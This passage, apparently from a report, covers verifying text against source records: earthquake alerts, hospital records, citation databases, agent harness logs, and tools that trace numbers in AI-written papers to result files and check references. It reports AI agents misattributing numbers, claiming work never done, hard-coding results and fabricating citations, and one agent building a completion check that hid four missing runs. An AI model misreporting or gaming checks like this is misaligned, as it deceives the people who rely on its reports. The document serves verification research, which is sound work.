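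In both errors that the recipes missed, the recipe computed something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the text and the recipe both gave 14 as the number of data series, but two were variants of other series, so the right answer was 12. Nguyen and Bagci require each recipe to include a one-line description of what it computes, which a person or a second model can compare with the sentence. The program doesn't make that comparison.

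## When source fields can be treated as true

Numbers bound to a source, or checked against it afterwards, are only as accurate as the source. On 21 June 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, from 1925 as if it had just happened. The story came from Quakebot, a program that copies values from US Geological Survey (USGS) alerts into a template.

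Researchers had been revising the 1925 earthquake's location in the official data. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the agency's notification software changed the year to 2025 and sent an alert. The newspaper told iMediaEthics that Quakebot's stories rely on USGS alone and that an editor reviews each one. Comparing the story with the alert wouldn't have caught the error, because the alert was wrong.

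Two other checks would have worked. One was to compare the alert with a second official source, the USGS website. CBS News reported that the earthquake never appeared there. The other was to check the alert's date, which was eight years in the future. A simple rule about date order could have caught this. The date was also why few news organisations reacted to the alert, according to BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*.

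### Five conditions

A field can serve as the truth against which to check a sentence if five conditions hold. Any of them could fail for run R-118:

- The field records the same quantity as the sentence. If "tasks" counts the tasks M2 attempted and the summary gives the size of the whole test, 240 and 250 can both be right.
- It concerns the same entity and time. If the developer updates M2 on 20 March without renaming it, the record no longer describes the model that people use.
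- Its unit and precision are known. If the team enters the first of the month whenever it doesn't know the day, "1 March" in the record doesn't contradict "14 March" in the text.
- The writer couldn't alter it. If the model that wrote the summary could also edit the record, a match between them proves little.
- It is wrong less often than the text.

The last condition is a matter of degree, and some simple probability shows how much depends on it.

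### What a disagreement shows

Suppose that a field is wrong with probability f and the text with probability t, and that the errors are independent. The text alone is wrong with probability t(1 − f), and the field alone with probability f(1 − t). Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the probability that the text is at fault when the two disagree is

t(1 − f) / [t(1 − f) + f(1 − t)].

If the field error rate f is 1% and the text error rate t is 5%, then among 10,000 claims the text alone is wrong in 495 and the field alone in 95. The text is therefore wrong in 495 of 590 disagreements, or 84%. If the two error rates are swapped, the figure drops to 16%, and about five out of six flags are false alarms. If the rates are equal, the text and the field are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree.

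Errors in the fields, like misread claims, cause a larger share of disagreements when the writer makes fewer mistakes. If the field error rate f stays at 1% and a new model cuts the text error rate t to 0.5%, the text is wrong in only a third of disagreements.

It is reasonable to assume that errors in the text and errors in the record are independent if the writer had another source of information, as a doctor who examined the patient would. The assumption fails if a language model writes only from the record. When the model copies a wrong field, the check passes. The model is also unlikely to state the right value where the record has a wrong one, so nearly every disagreement is the model's own mistake. This makes the flags more reliable than the formula suggests. But if 1% of the fields are wrong, about 1% of the claims are false and still pass the check.

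### Patient records

Hospitals store much of the same information twice, in database tables and in the notes that doctors and nurses write. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 105 notes about intensive care patients with the same hospital's tables. Annotators looked up 4,101 items from the notes, such as test results and drugs, and 1,168 of them (28%) disagreed with the tables. The paper labels these items "inconsistent" instead of "refuted" because either source can contain errors.

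A disagreement rate can't show which source is worse. If only the notes contained errors, a rate of 28% would mean that 28% of their items were wrong. But the rate would also be about 28% if the notes and the tables were each wrong 17% of the time, independently.

Many of the disagreements may not have been clinicians' mistakes. Some 56% concerned time, and in 58% of those, or about a third of all disagreements, the note and the table differed by one hour. Kwon and colleagues suspect the record software caused these. To avoid creating more such disagreements, the annotators matched the precision of each check to the note's wording. An exact time had to match exactly, but "around the time of patient admission" allowed a day on either side. If a discharge summary gave no time, they searched the whole hospital stay.

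Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, extended the comparison to statements that need interpretation, such as whether a patient's condition was improving. Of 8,042 items in 105 notes, 2,195 (27%) were inconsistent. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and 16% to 17% in the notes doctors and nurses write during it.

They also built an automatic checker that discards mentions of past illnesses and future plans before looking anything up, because the tables mostly cover the current stay. A note may accurately mention an operation from ten years ago that no table lists. Without this filter, the share of the checker's labels that were right fell from 72% to 63%, while the share of annotated items it labelled correctly rose only from 77% to 80%.

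When two sources disagree, it takes a third to find out which is wrong. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared drug infusions recorded at the bedside with the hospital's tables. Agreement with the table of administered drugs averaged only 31% per patient, but 175 of the 199 errors were missing entries and 24 were wrong doses. A checker should return the verdict "not reached" for a missing entry, because if it assumes that the patient received no drug, it will flag true sentences.

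*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on filling in a cancer research database from German medical notes. In the test data, 8.6% of the model's entries had a wrong value. An expert who checked the staff's entries found that about 7.5% needed correction. With these rates, the formula gives a 54% chance that the model is wrong when the two disagree, so assuming the model is at fault is hardly better than guessing. The comparison is rough because the test covered only ten patients and some of the corrections filled in blanks.

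In the same data, nine of the ten reference dates for the patients' diagnoses fall on the first of a month, which suggests that the notes often gave only the month. Nachbar and colleagues treated dates within 14 days of each other as clinically acceptable. If the stored "1 December" means "sometime in December", this tolerance covers only the first half of the month. Comparing only the month and year would be better.

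Agreement between two sources can also be misleading. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* (Chuang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined diagnoses of gum disease at two dental centres. Two specialists reviewed a sample of the charts. The coded fields gave the right stage of disease in 44.5% of cases at one centre and 48.9% at the other, compared with 50.9% and 51.6% for the written notes. The fields were therefore no more accurate than the notes, and possibly less accurate.

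Yet where both a code and a note existed, they agreed 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed in at most about half of the cases, even if every pair of wrong diagnoses had matched. The likely explanation is that the same clinician usually fills in both. If the accuracy figures hold for these patients too, the code and the note matched but were both wrong in more than a third of cases, and a checker that compared them would have passed all of those.

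### Publication years and citation counts

Bibliographic databases used to check references can disagree even on seemingly simple facts, such as a paper's year and authors. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared two large databases, OpenAlex and Web of Science. Among 5.9 million articles in both, the publication year differed for 8.1% and the number of authors for 1.2%.

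Mongeon and colleagues looked up a sample of 394 differences and found that in most of them, one database gave the year an article first appeared online and the other gave the year of the journal issue. Both years were correct in these cases, which means the 8.1% isn't an error rate. Neither database followed one convention throughout, so a checker can't resolve the differences by always preferring one of them.

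Author counts have a similar problem. For a paper by two people and a ten-member group, Web of Science usually counts three authors, while OpenAlex counts two or twelve, depending on whether the publisher's page lists the group's members. Among 127 differences that didn't involve a group, OpenAlex was right 75% of the time, but its accuracy depended on how the counts differed. When they differed by one, OpenAlex was right in 62 of 70 cases. When Web of Science listed at least four more authors, Web of Science was right in 14 of 16 cases. A single value of f for a field can therefore be wrong for the particular disagreement a checker has to settle.

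Mongeon and colleagues point out that this method can't find errors that both databases share. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) describes a large error of this kind. Articles in these journals have an article number instead of page numbers, but the interface that other databases use to collect the publisher's data omits this number in most formats and gives every article a starting page of 1. As a result, citations of many articles seem to be credited to article 1 of the same volume. In both *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports*, five of the ten most cited articles have the number 1.

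Kriváchy found the same distortion in Crossref, OpenCitations, Semantic Scholar and the journals' own websites. Comparing all four would do little to expose the error, because it probably has the same origin in each.

Even checking whether a paper exists can go wrong. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a paper that Google Scholar lists but that was never published. In another case, Semantic Scholar's entry cuts off the end of a title, so a strict comparison would flag a citation that gives the full title. *Beyond openness* (2025) found an article from 2012 that OpenAlex dates to 2026. A rule against future dates would have caught this error in 2025, but not from 2026 onward.

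### Values that change

Some fields are correct when a writer uses them but change within a day. Eleven minutes after an earthquake in Arkansas in 2011, the monitoring system released a preliminary magnitude of 4.0. A software problem later added a second entry with a magnitude of 4.7, which staff removed within 16 minutes. An hour after the earthquake, the magnitude changed to 3.8. USGS calls the 4.7 an error and the change from 4.0 to 3.8 standard procedure. A reporter who wrote "preliminary magnitude 4.0" half an hour after the earthquake was correct, but a check against today's record would flag the sentence. Jo and colleagues' tool flagged the football article on lifetime bans for the same kind of reason.

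The remedy is to save a dated snapshot of the record with the text. Comparing the text with the snapshot shows whether the writer used the data correctly, and comparing it with the current record shows whether the text needs an update. A single verdict of "contradicted" would not distinguish a writer's error from outdated text.

Researchers who study databases already report when their data was collected. Mongeon and colleagues used the February 2024 snapshot of OpenAlex and warn that some of the problems may since have been fixed. Kriváchy gives the day he collected his main citation counts. He also used archived web pages to show that the distortion already existed in about 2020.

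Without a snapshot, a weaker test is sometimes possible. Citation counts normally only rise, so "cited 120 times" is consistent with a current count of 150 but not with one of 100. But corrections to the data can lower a count. If the databases reassign the citations wrongly credited to article 1, its count will fall, and the test will flag older texts that accurately reported the higher count.

### Records that the writer controls

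The log of an AI agent's actions usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Such records can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept their own log.

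A record can be false even if it has a cryptographic seal. Dai and colleagues made another harness write 28 false records, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the others. They also gave the harness a hash chain, a series of codes that reveals any later change to a record. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

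Careful reading didn't help much either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a Claude model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Comparing the records with a log recorded from outside the harness worked far better. The log captured the harness's actions and its traffic with the model. In one test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

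A separate log of each run doesn't show whether someone left out other runs. The claim that R-118 was M2's "best result yet" could pass every check if the team had deleted a better run. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this by having the experimenter sign a list of all planned runs before starting. In a trial with 30 planned runs, withholding the final record of one run changed the verdict on completeness to "inconclusive". The same operator held all the keys, so the trial didn't test whether the system could resist a dishonest operator. Zhu and Chang also acknowledge that no such system can detect a run that never passed through it.

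### Checking a paper against its code

An AI agent that writes a paper has usually produced the results files too, so a number in the text can match the file even if no experiment produced it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ReAgent, a system that compares such papers with their code and then tries to rerun the experiments.

Shen and colleagues started with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, each of which should have come with a report. They could audit only 96. Of the other 92, 79 lacked the necessary data or trained model, ten lacked the code and three lacked the report. The researchers classified these 92 as unverifiable instead of inconsistent, so their error rates apply only to the 96 they could audit.

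ReAgent's static check lists a paper's claims and looks for the code, data and settings behind each one, without running any code. To evaluate the check, the researchers audited all 96 repositories themselves, using Claude models to suggest possible problems. They found at least one problem in 28 of the repositories.

| Problem visible in the code | Cases |
|---|---|
| The main steps of a method differ from the description | 10 |
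| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| A described method is missing | 4 |
| Reported settings are missing or replaced by fixed values | 4 |
| A module exists, but the program bypasses it or never calls it | 1 |
| Results are hard-coded, meaning typed into the program instead of computed | 1 |
| The code uses invented data or a small subset instead of the stated dataset | 0 |
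| Other problems, such as undocumented settings | 6 |

The dynamic check reruns the experiments and compares the new results with those in the paper. ReAgent may repair file paths and similar details but may not change the method. It separates results that don't match from experiments it couldn't complete. In one case, the paper reported an image quality score of 32.24 and the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent recorded the test as "blocked" instead of calling the paper wrong.

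Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported results, and eight of those 33 also had a problem in the code. In these eight, the program really did output the reported number, but it didn't do what the paper described. This violates the condition that a field must record the same quantity as the sentence. For example, if test answers leaked into training, a rerun can return the same score, but that score doesn't measure how well the method works on new data. ReAgent's static check caught seven of the eight.

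ReAgent is still far from reliable. Its published scores imply that its static check flagged 39 of the 96 repositories, of which 23 had a problem, and missed five others that did. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model, GPT-5.4, flagged 66 and was right about 19. An older auditing method found all 28 with problems but flagged 94 repositories in total, so its verdicts were of little use. ReAgent did better at deciding whether results could be reproduced, with 91% of its verdicts correct, compared with 66% for answering "no" every time.

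Outsiders often lack what they need for an exact rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or the random seeds. Seeds are the starting values that make a program's random choices repeatable. Without them, a rerun may give a slightly different score even if the original was honestly reported, and the checker again has to decide how large a difference to allow.

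## Whether a matching value shows that a claim is right

Even when every field in the source is accurate, a number in the text can match the wrong field. Suppose that M1 scored 76.3% on 14 March and M2 scored 71.3%, but the summary gives M2 a score of 76.3%. A value match, which checks only whether the number occurs somewhere in the source, finds M1's score and reports no problem. This error is a misattribution, a real value reported for the wrong entity, metric, run or time.

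Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on such errors. They tried to trace the numbers in papers written by AI agents to the agents' own result files.

### Papers with their files attached

The papers come from the benchmark on which two model judges disagreed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) built it by having ten scientists propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 existing papers, nearly all their own, and list the conditions each follow-up had to meet. An agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran experiments, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs. The agent's instructions stated all the conditions, including that every number in the new paper must trace to a log entry.

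None of the 135 submissions met every condition. Among the 114 that failed the integrity check, the judge found 90 in which the paper didn't match the code, 85 in which reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 that claimed work the agent had never done. Only two presented typed-in results as computed.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, which matched the schedule, but the schedule left out four planned runs that never took place.

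The judge's verdict that a number contradicts the evidence doesn't show where the number came from. The agent may have invented it or copied it from the wrong run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could investigate this because the benchmark's public release includes the agents' working directories.

### Where the wrong numbers came from

They sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and labelled each by hand. They called a number *traceable* if a result entry gave it for the quantity the sentence described, *wrong source* if the value occurred only for something else, and *not found* if no entry supported it. They labelled settings and extraction errors *not a claim*.

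| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 |
| Wrong source | 47 |
| Not found | 6 |
| Not a claim | 45 |

Of the 211 actual claims, 53 had no proper support, and 47 of those 53 (89%) had a matching value elsewhere in the files. The team deliberately sampled many numbers that its automatic checker had certified, and after weighting to correct for this, the share was 81%. Some of the six numbers in the "not found" group seem to come from other publications and others from calculations that the agent never saved, so they aren't necessarily invented.

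The misattributed numbers followed a few patterns:

| What the paper reported | What the file recorded under that value |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for a single seed |
| An error of 0.144 for the control condition | The error of a different condition |
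| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| An encoder result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

Checking for a matching value catches few such errors. The check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other.

But the same weakness makes it hard to say how many of the 47 numbers were misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took 1,351 numbers from the papers and made each one wrong by shifting its last decimal place by seven units. Value matching still accepted 87.4% of them, because the files contain so many values. At that rate, about 46 of 53 invented numbers would match something by chance. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 50 matched, so a match is weak evidence that the agent took the number from the files.

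The first four rows of the table are more convincing than the counts because the matching entry in each describes something close to what the paper reported. An agent could easily confuse a method with its baseline. It seems less likely to confuse an overhead factor with a timer, so the 1.57 match may well be a coincidence. Misattribution is probably common in these papers, but 81% may be too high.

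### Finding the right entry

The value alone can't identify its source, so the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around the number with those around each matching entry. The checker uses fixed rules throughout.

The program first extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and checks those with at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers because most are counts, years or labels. In the summary of R-118, it would check 76.3% but not 183 or 240. For each number, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.

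It then collects every number from the result files, along with the words that describe it, such as a column heading or the names leading to it in a JSON file. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent wrote down isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also marks bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because papers rarely quote summary results from such data.

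A number v with d decimals matches an entry u if

|λu − v| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d),

where λ is 1 or, for percentages, either 1 or 100. This is Klymenko's tolerance with the conversion to percentages built in, so 76.3% just matches R-118's stored score of 0.7625. The program adds a tiny extra margin so that a computer's inexact storage of decimals doesn't turn such a borderline case into a mismatch.

The next step scores each matching entry outside the bulk data. If C is the set of content words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words describing the entry, the score is

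s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|).

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator penalizes long descriptions that overlap with everything. The number's score S is the highest score of any matching entry.

For example, the false claim that M2 scored 76.3% might have the words "March", "M2", "passed" and "tasks" around the number, while M1's entry has the words "M1", "passed" and "share". The two lists have one word in common and six different words in total, so the score is 1/√(6 · 4), or 0.20. An entry with "M2" in place of "M1" would score 2/√(5 · 4), or 0.45.

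Finally, the program tests whether the score could be a coincidence. It creates ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one:

v + k · 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8, ±10.

For 76.3% these are 76.1%, 76.5% and so on, out to 75.3% and 77.3%. Each decoy goes through the same matching and scoring, with the same surrounding words. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11.

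The p-value is 1/11 (0.09) if no decoy does as well as the number being checked, and 2/11 (0.18) if one does. A wrong number that is no more likely than its decoys to match a suitable entry has at most a 1 in 11 chance of beating them all.

The checker gives each number one of three verdicts, none of which means "contradicted". It *certifies* a number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. It labels a number *untraced* if no entry outside the bulk data matches, and *unattributed* in all other cases.

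M1's score of 76.3% would pass the first threshold even though the sentence is about M2. If no decoy matched a similar entry, the checker would certify the false claim. Comparing words makes misattribution easier to catch but doesn't rule it out, because the model's name gets no more weight than any other word.

### 0.8749 and 0.1000

In one paper, an agent reports that the half-chain entropy, a measure of quantum entanglement, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match this value. The better match is labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and contains 0.87487, which differs from the printed number by 0.00003, within the allowed 0.00005. It scores 0.38, higher than any of the decoy values, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, so the checker certifies the number. The annotators also judged the number traceable.

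Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a check that only compares values would accept it. The highest-scoring entry is a setting in a training configuration, but its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source. The right outcome depended on a difference of 0.01, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the threshold before they labelled any numbers.

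### What each part contributes

The checker gave the verdict "supported" to 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On submissions the team set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of 29.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of shifted numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
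| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 87.4% |
| Value occurs outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 71.7% |
| Word score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 92% | 18.9% |
| Better than all ten decoys | 120 | 104 | 87% | 3.8% |
| Word score and decoys together | 85 | 78 | 92% | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the word score. On the labelled claims, adding the decoy test doesn't improve precision, and it makes the checker lose 17 traceable numbers to remove one bad one. However, it cuts the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3% (last column). The decoy test is therefore worth keeping if an agent might invent numbers, but could be left out if the only concern is that it will copy real numbers carelessly.

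Alfaqeeh and colleagues also replaced the word score with a measure of similarity in meaning, computed by a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. At about the same precision, this version certified 21 claims, compared with 57 for the original. File labels such as "rel_l2_std" are abbreviations, and the labels for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by only three letters. A language model given the same entries found many more of the traceable numbers but also accepted more misattributed ones.

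### Numbers without a certificate

The checker is right about most of the numbers it certifies, but it certifies only 23% of the claims it evaluates and finds only about a third of the traceable ones.

The annotators judged most uncertified claims traceable, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as errors. They judged 19 of 31 traceable in the final test (57% after weighting) and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample (72% after weighting). Using a missing certificate as an error flag would catch 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the two samples, but 80 of the 126 flags would be false alarms.

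Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases it had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, usually because one sentence reported several results and the extra words diluted the overlap. In six cases the decoys did equally well, as happens in dense tables of similar results. In the other 18, a wrong entry scored higher than the right one. An agent could prevent many of these misses by giving its results descriptive names and reporting them one at a time.

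Comparing agents by their share of certified numbers is also risky because the share depends on how each agent writes. Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8% to 17% from the other seven agents. The researchers attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, since the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. Traceability can't fully explain the gap, because if 76% of Astra's numbers have certificates and 92% of certificates are right, the checker must have found at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers. Astra's files or sentences are evidently easier for the checker to match, though the comparison included only four of Astra's submissions.

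Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. The benchmark's judge passed it on 90% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, even though 99% of them occur somewhere in its files. For each paper, the judge applies only two or three criteria about tracing numbers, so it may have checked mainly headline results that were correct. The team read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but were in crowded sentences, and that the agent had calculated others while writing. Fourteen numbers are too few to show whether the agent reported its results carelessly or the checker works poorly on its writing.

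### How good the labels are

All these results depend on hand labels from two members of the research team. The two agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled (a kappa of 0.89). These scores were calculated after the first annotator changed four labels that an AI-assisted review found to break the written rules. Without the changes, kappa was 0.75. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The earlier sample's count of misattributions may therefore be too low.

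The annotators worked from the three entries that matched best, though they could open other files. If the right entry wasn't among the three, they may have labelled a traceable number as misattributed. They may also have accepted a wrong entry that the program ranked highly. They didn't see the checker's verdicts, which removes the most direct source of bias. Still, 53 unsupported numbers from a handful of papers on computational science can't give a reliable rate for other kinds of text.

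### Identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

Checking references has the same weakness as checking numbers. Most recent papers have a permanent identifier, such as a DOI (digital object identifier) or a number in the preprint archive arXiv. The simplest check is whether the identifier exists, but an existing identifier may belong to a different paper from the one the author meant.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which a model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that belongs to a paper on orthodontics. In another case, a paper on immunotherapy received the identifier of one on economics. Both identifiers exist, so a program that checks only whether an identifier exists would accept both references.

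False references can also mix parts of real ones. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27 combined real and false details. One of these cites a real paper on testing how models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. In four cases the most obvious fault was a working identifier that led to a different paper, and Ansari recorded this as a secondary fault in another 29. One person classified all the citations and the categories overlap, so the exact shares are uncertain.

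The reverse also happens. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 surveys of research on language models and found 30 references to real papers whose identifiers led to other works. These were mistakes in describing real sources, but two fabricated references had the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted. One gave the number of the well-known paper "Self-Refine" but changed the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who followed the link would find a paper on the right subject with nearly the same title.

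### Looking up a reference

A better check retrieves the record behind the identifier and compares it with the reference. İlter's program looks up the DOI, if there is one, and compares the registered title with the cited title. It measures similarity by how many characters must change to turn one title into the other. The titles match if they are at least 85% similar and every important word in the cited title has a close counterpart in the other. If the similarity is below 50%, the program records that the identifier belongs to a different work. It then does the same with the arXiv number, using both the first and the latest title because authors sometimes rename a paper. If neither identifier confirms the reference, it searches the databases Crossref and OpenAlex.

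If the best result falls between 50% and 85%, the program labels the reference a partial match. It labels a reference "not found" only if every search finished without a similar title. If a search failed, it labels the reference "not checked", because a database's refusal of an automated request doesn't show that the paper doesn't exist.

Library access can greatly affect whether a search finds an article. In a related task, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had AI tools search for 102 known articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them on the open web and 82 after the researchers logged in to a university library. Claude Code went from 15 to 79. The articles were harder to find by a phrase in their text than they would be by title, but the result still suggests that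 a failed search may be weak evidence that an article doesn't exist.

Matching titles alone also misses many fabrications. Of the 13 that İlter eventually identified, the first pass had classed eight as partial matches because they resembled real works. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine fakes that recombined details of real publications. In five cases the title had changed so much that the search never found the real paper, so there were no authors to compare. A person had to read the entries to find the fakes.

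Some checkers compare every field. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes one called CiteTracer, which first removes harmless differences such as capitalization and standard abbreviations. It then marks each field as a match, a mismatch, or missing if either the reference or the record has no value. Language models handle the cases these rules can't settle, and the final verdict can be real, fabricated or "potential". Marking missing fields separately serves the same purpose as "not reached".

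### When a good title outweighs the authors

The AtomGPT reference checker, a public web tool, instead combines the fields into one score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe how it works. A language model splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year, and the program searches the database Semantic Scholar for similar papers. Each candidate receives the score

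S = 0.60t + 0.25a + 0.15j,

where t is the similarity of the titles, a is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear on the real paper, and j is the similarity of the journals, all from 0 to 100. The program keeps the highest score. It calls a reference "verified" from 80, "partial" from 60 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The year doesn't count.

The tool labelled 66 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. It therefore caught 94% if we count every reference it declined to verify, or 66% if we count only those it labelled likely hallucinated. Author names exposed the fakes more clearly than titles did. Across the citations for which each score was available, similarity averaged 8 for authors and 62 for titles.

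The formula nevertheless gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors. An exact title is worth 60 points, so the tool can never label a reference that copies a real title as likely hallucinated, however wrong the rest is. Missing fields make this worse, because the program replaces their scores with the title's. A fake with a real title, no journal, and one correct author out of three scores 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, which counts as verified. Two of the six missed fakes had exactly these scores. A third had neither authors nor a journal that the program could read, so it scored 100 on its title alone.

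Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show how often the tool flags real references, because the test included none. A program that rejected every reference would have caught all 100 fakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran a more informative test of five other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

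| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Hallucinator had the highest precision of the five, and about half of its flags were right. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so it did no better than chance. Many of the false alarms came from errors in reading PDF files and from gaps in the databases.

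These figures would look much worse on an ordinary reference list, where few entries are fake. If RefChecker flagged sound references at the same rate in İlter's surveys, it would raise over 4,500 false alarms to find 13 fabrications. CiteTracer seems to do better. It caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions and was also 97.1% accurate on a test set that included correct references. But Li and colleagues built that test set from references with unusually complete records, which are easier to verify than typical ones.

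### How many references are fake

Models often invent references when they have to supply them from memory. Topaz and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to provide it without web search. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of 24,518 answers, and only 14.9% of answers were correct in every field tested. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% invented and 31.8% fully correct. The task was harder than it sounds because the reference removed from 50 of the passages was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name.

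Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the journal and 95.8% for the year. Typically the first author was correct and the others were invented. A checker that compares only the title, first author and year would miss most of these errors.

Published papers contain far fewer fakes, partly because authors find many references themselves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail such a search, so they measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models became common. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (medicine), 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). If the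 trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections would have gained about 147,000 false references in 2025.

This method avoids accusing anyone wrongly, but it can't identify which references are false, and it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. It also counts only references to titles that don't exist, so it misses a real title cited with the wrong authors or identifier.

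A different audit, which Badalova and Mayr summarize, did look for individual fake references in biomedical papers. It found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in 1 of every 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education research and confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated. At the largest conference in that study, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

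İlter found a lower rate of fabricated references, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%), and 11 of the 13 were in two papers. The first version of the study had reported 17%. Its program read references from PDF files, where lost spaces often joined an identifier to the text after it. The program then looked up the combined string, found nothing, and recorded the reference as fake. It also counted pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 references it recorded as fake was actually fabricated. Most of the real fabrications were in papers from which the program had extracted no references.

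### A real paper that doesn't support the sentence

A reference can pass every test so far and still not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose the summary of R-118 cites a real paper, with the right title, authors and identifier, for the claim that M2 is the best model at planning. If the paper covers only tests of M1, the citation is wrong even though every bibliographic field matches. Comparing those fields can't reveal the error, because they don't include the paper's findings.

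Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking reports written by AI research tools. In the first step, ordinary code can pair each citation with its sentence by following the report's markup. The pipeline then fetches the cited page and scores each pair separately on three aspects of quality.

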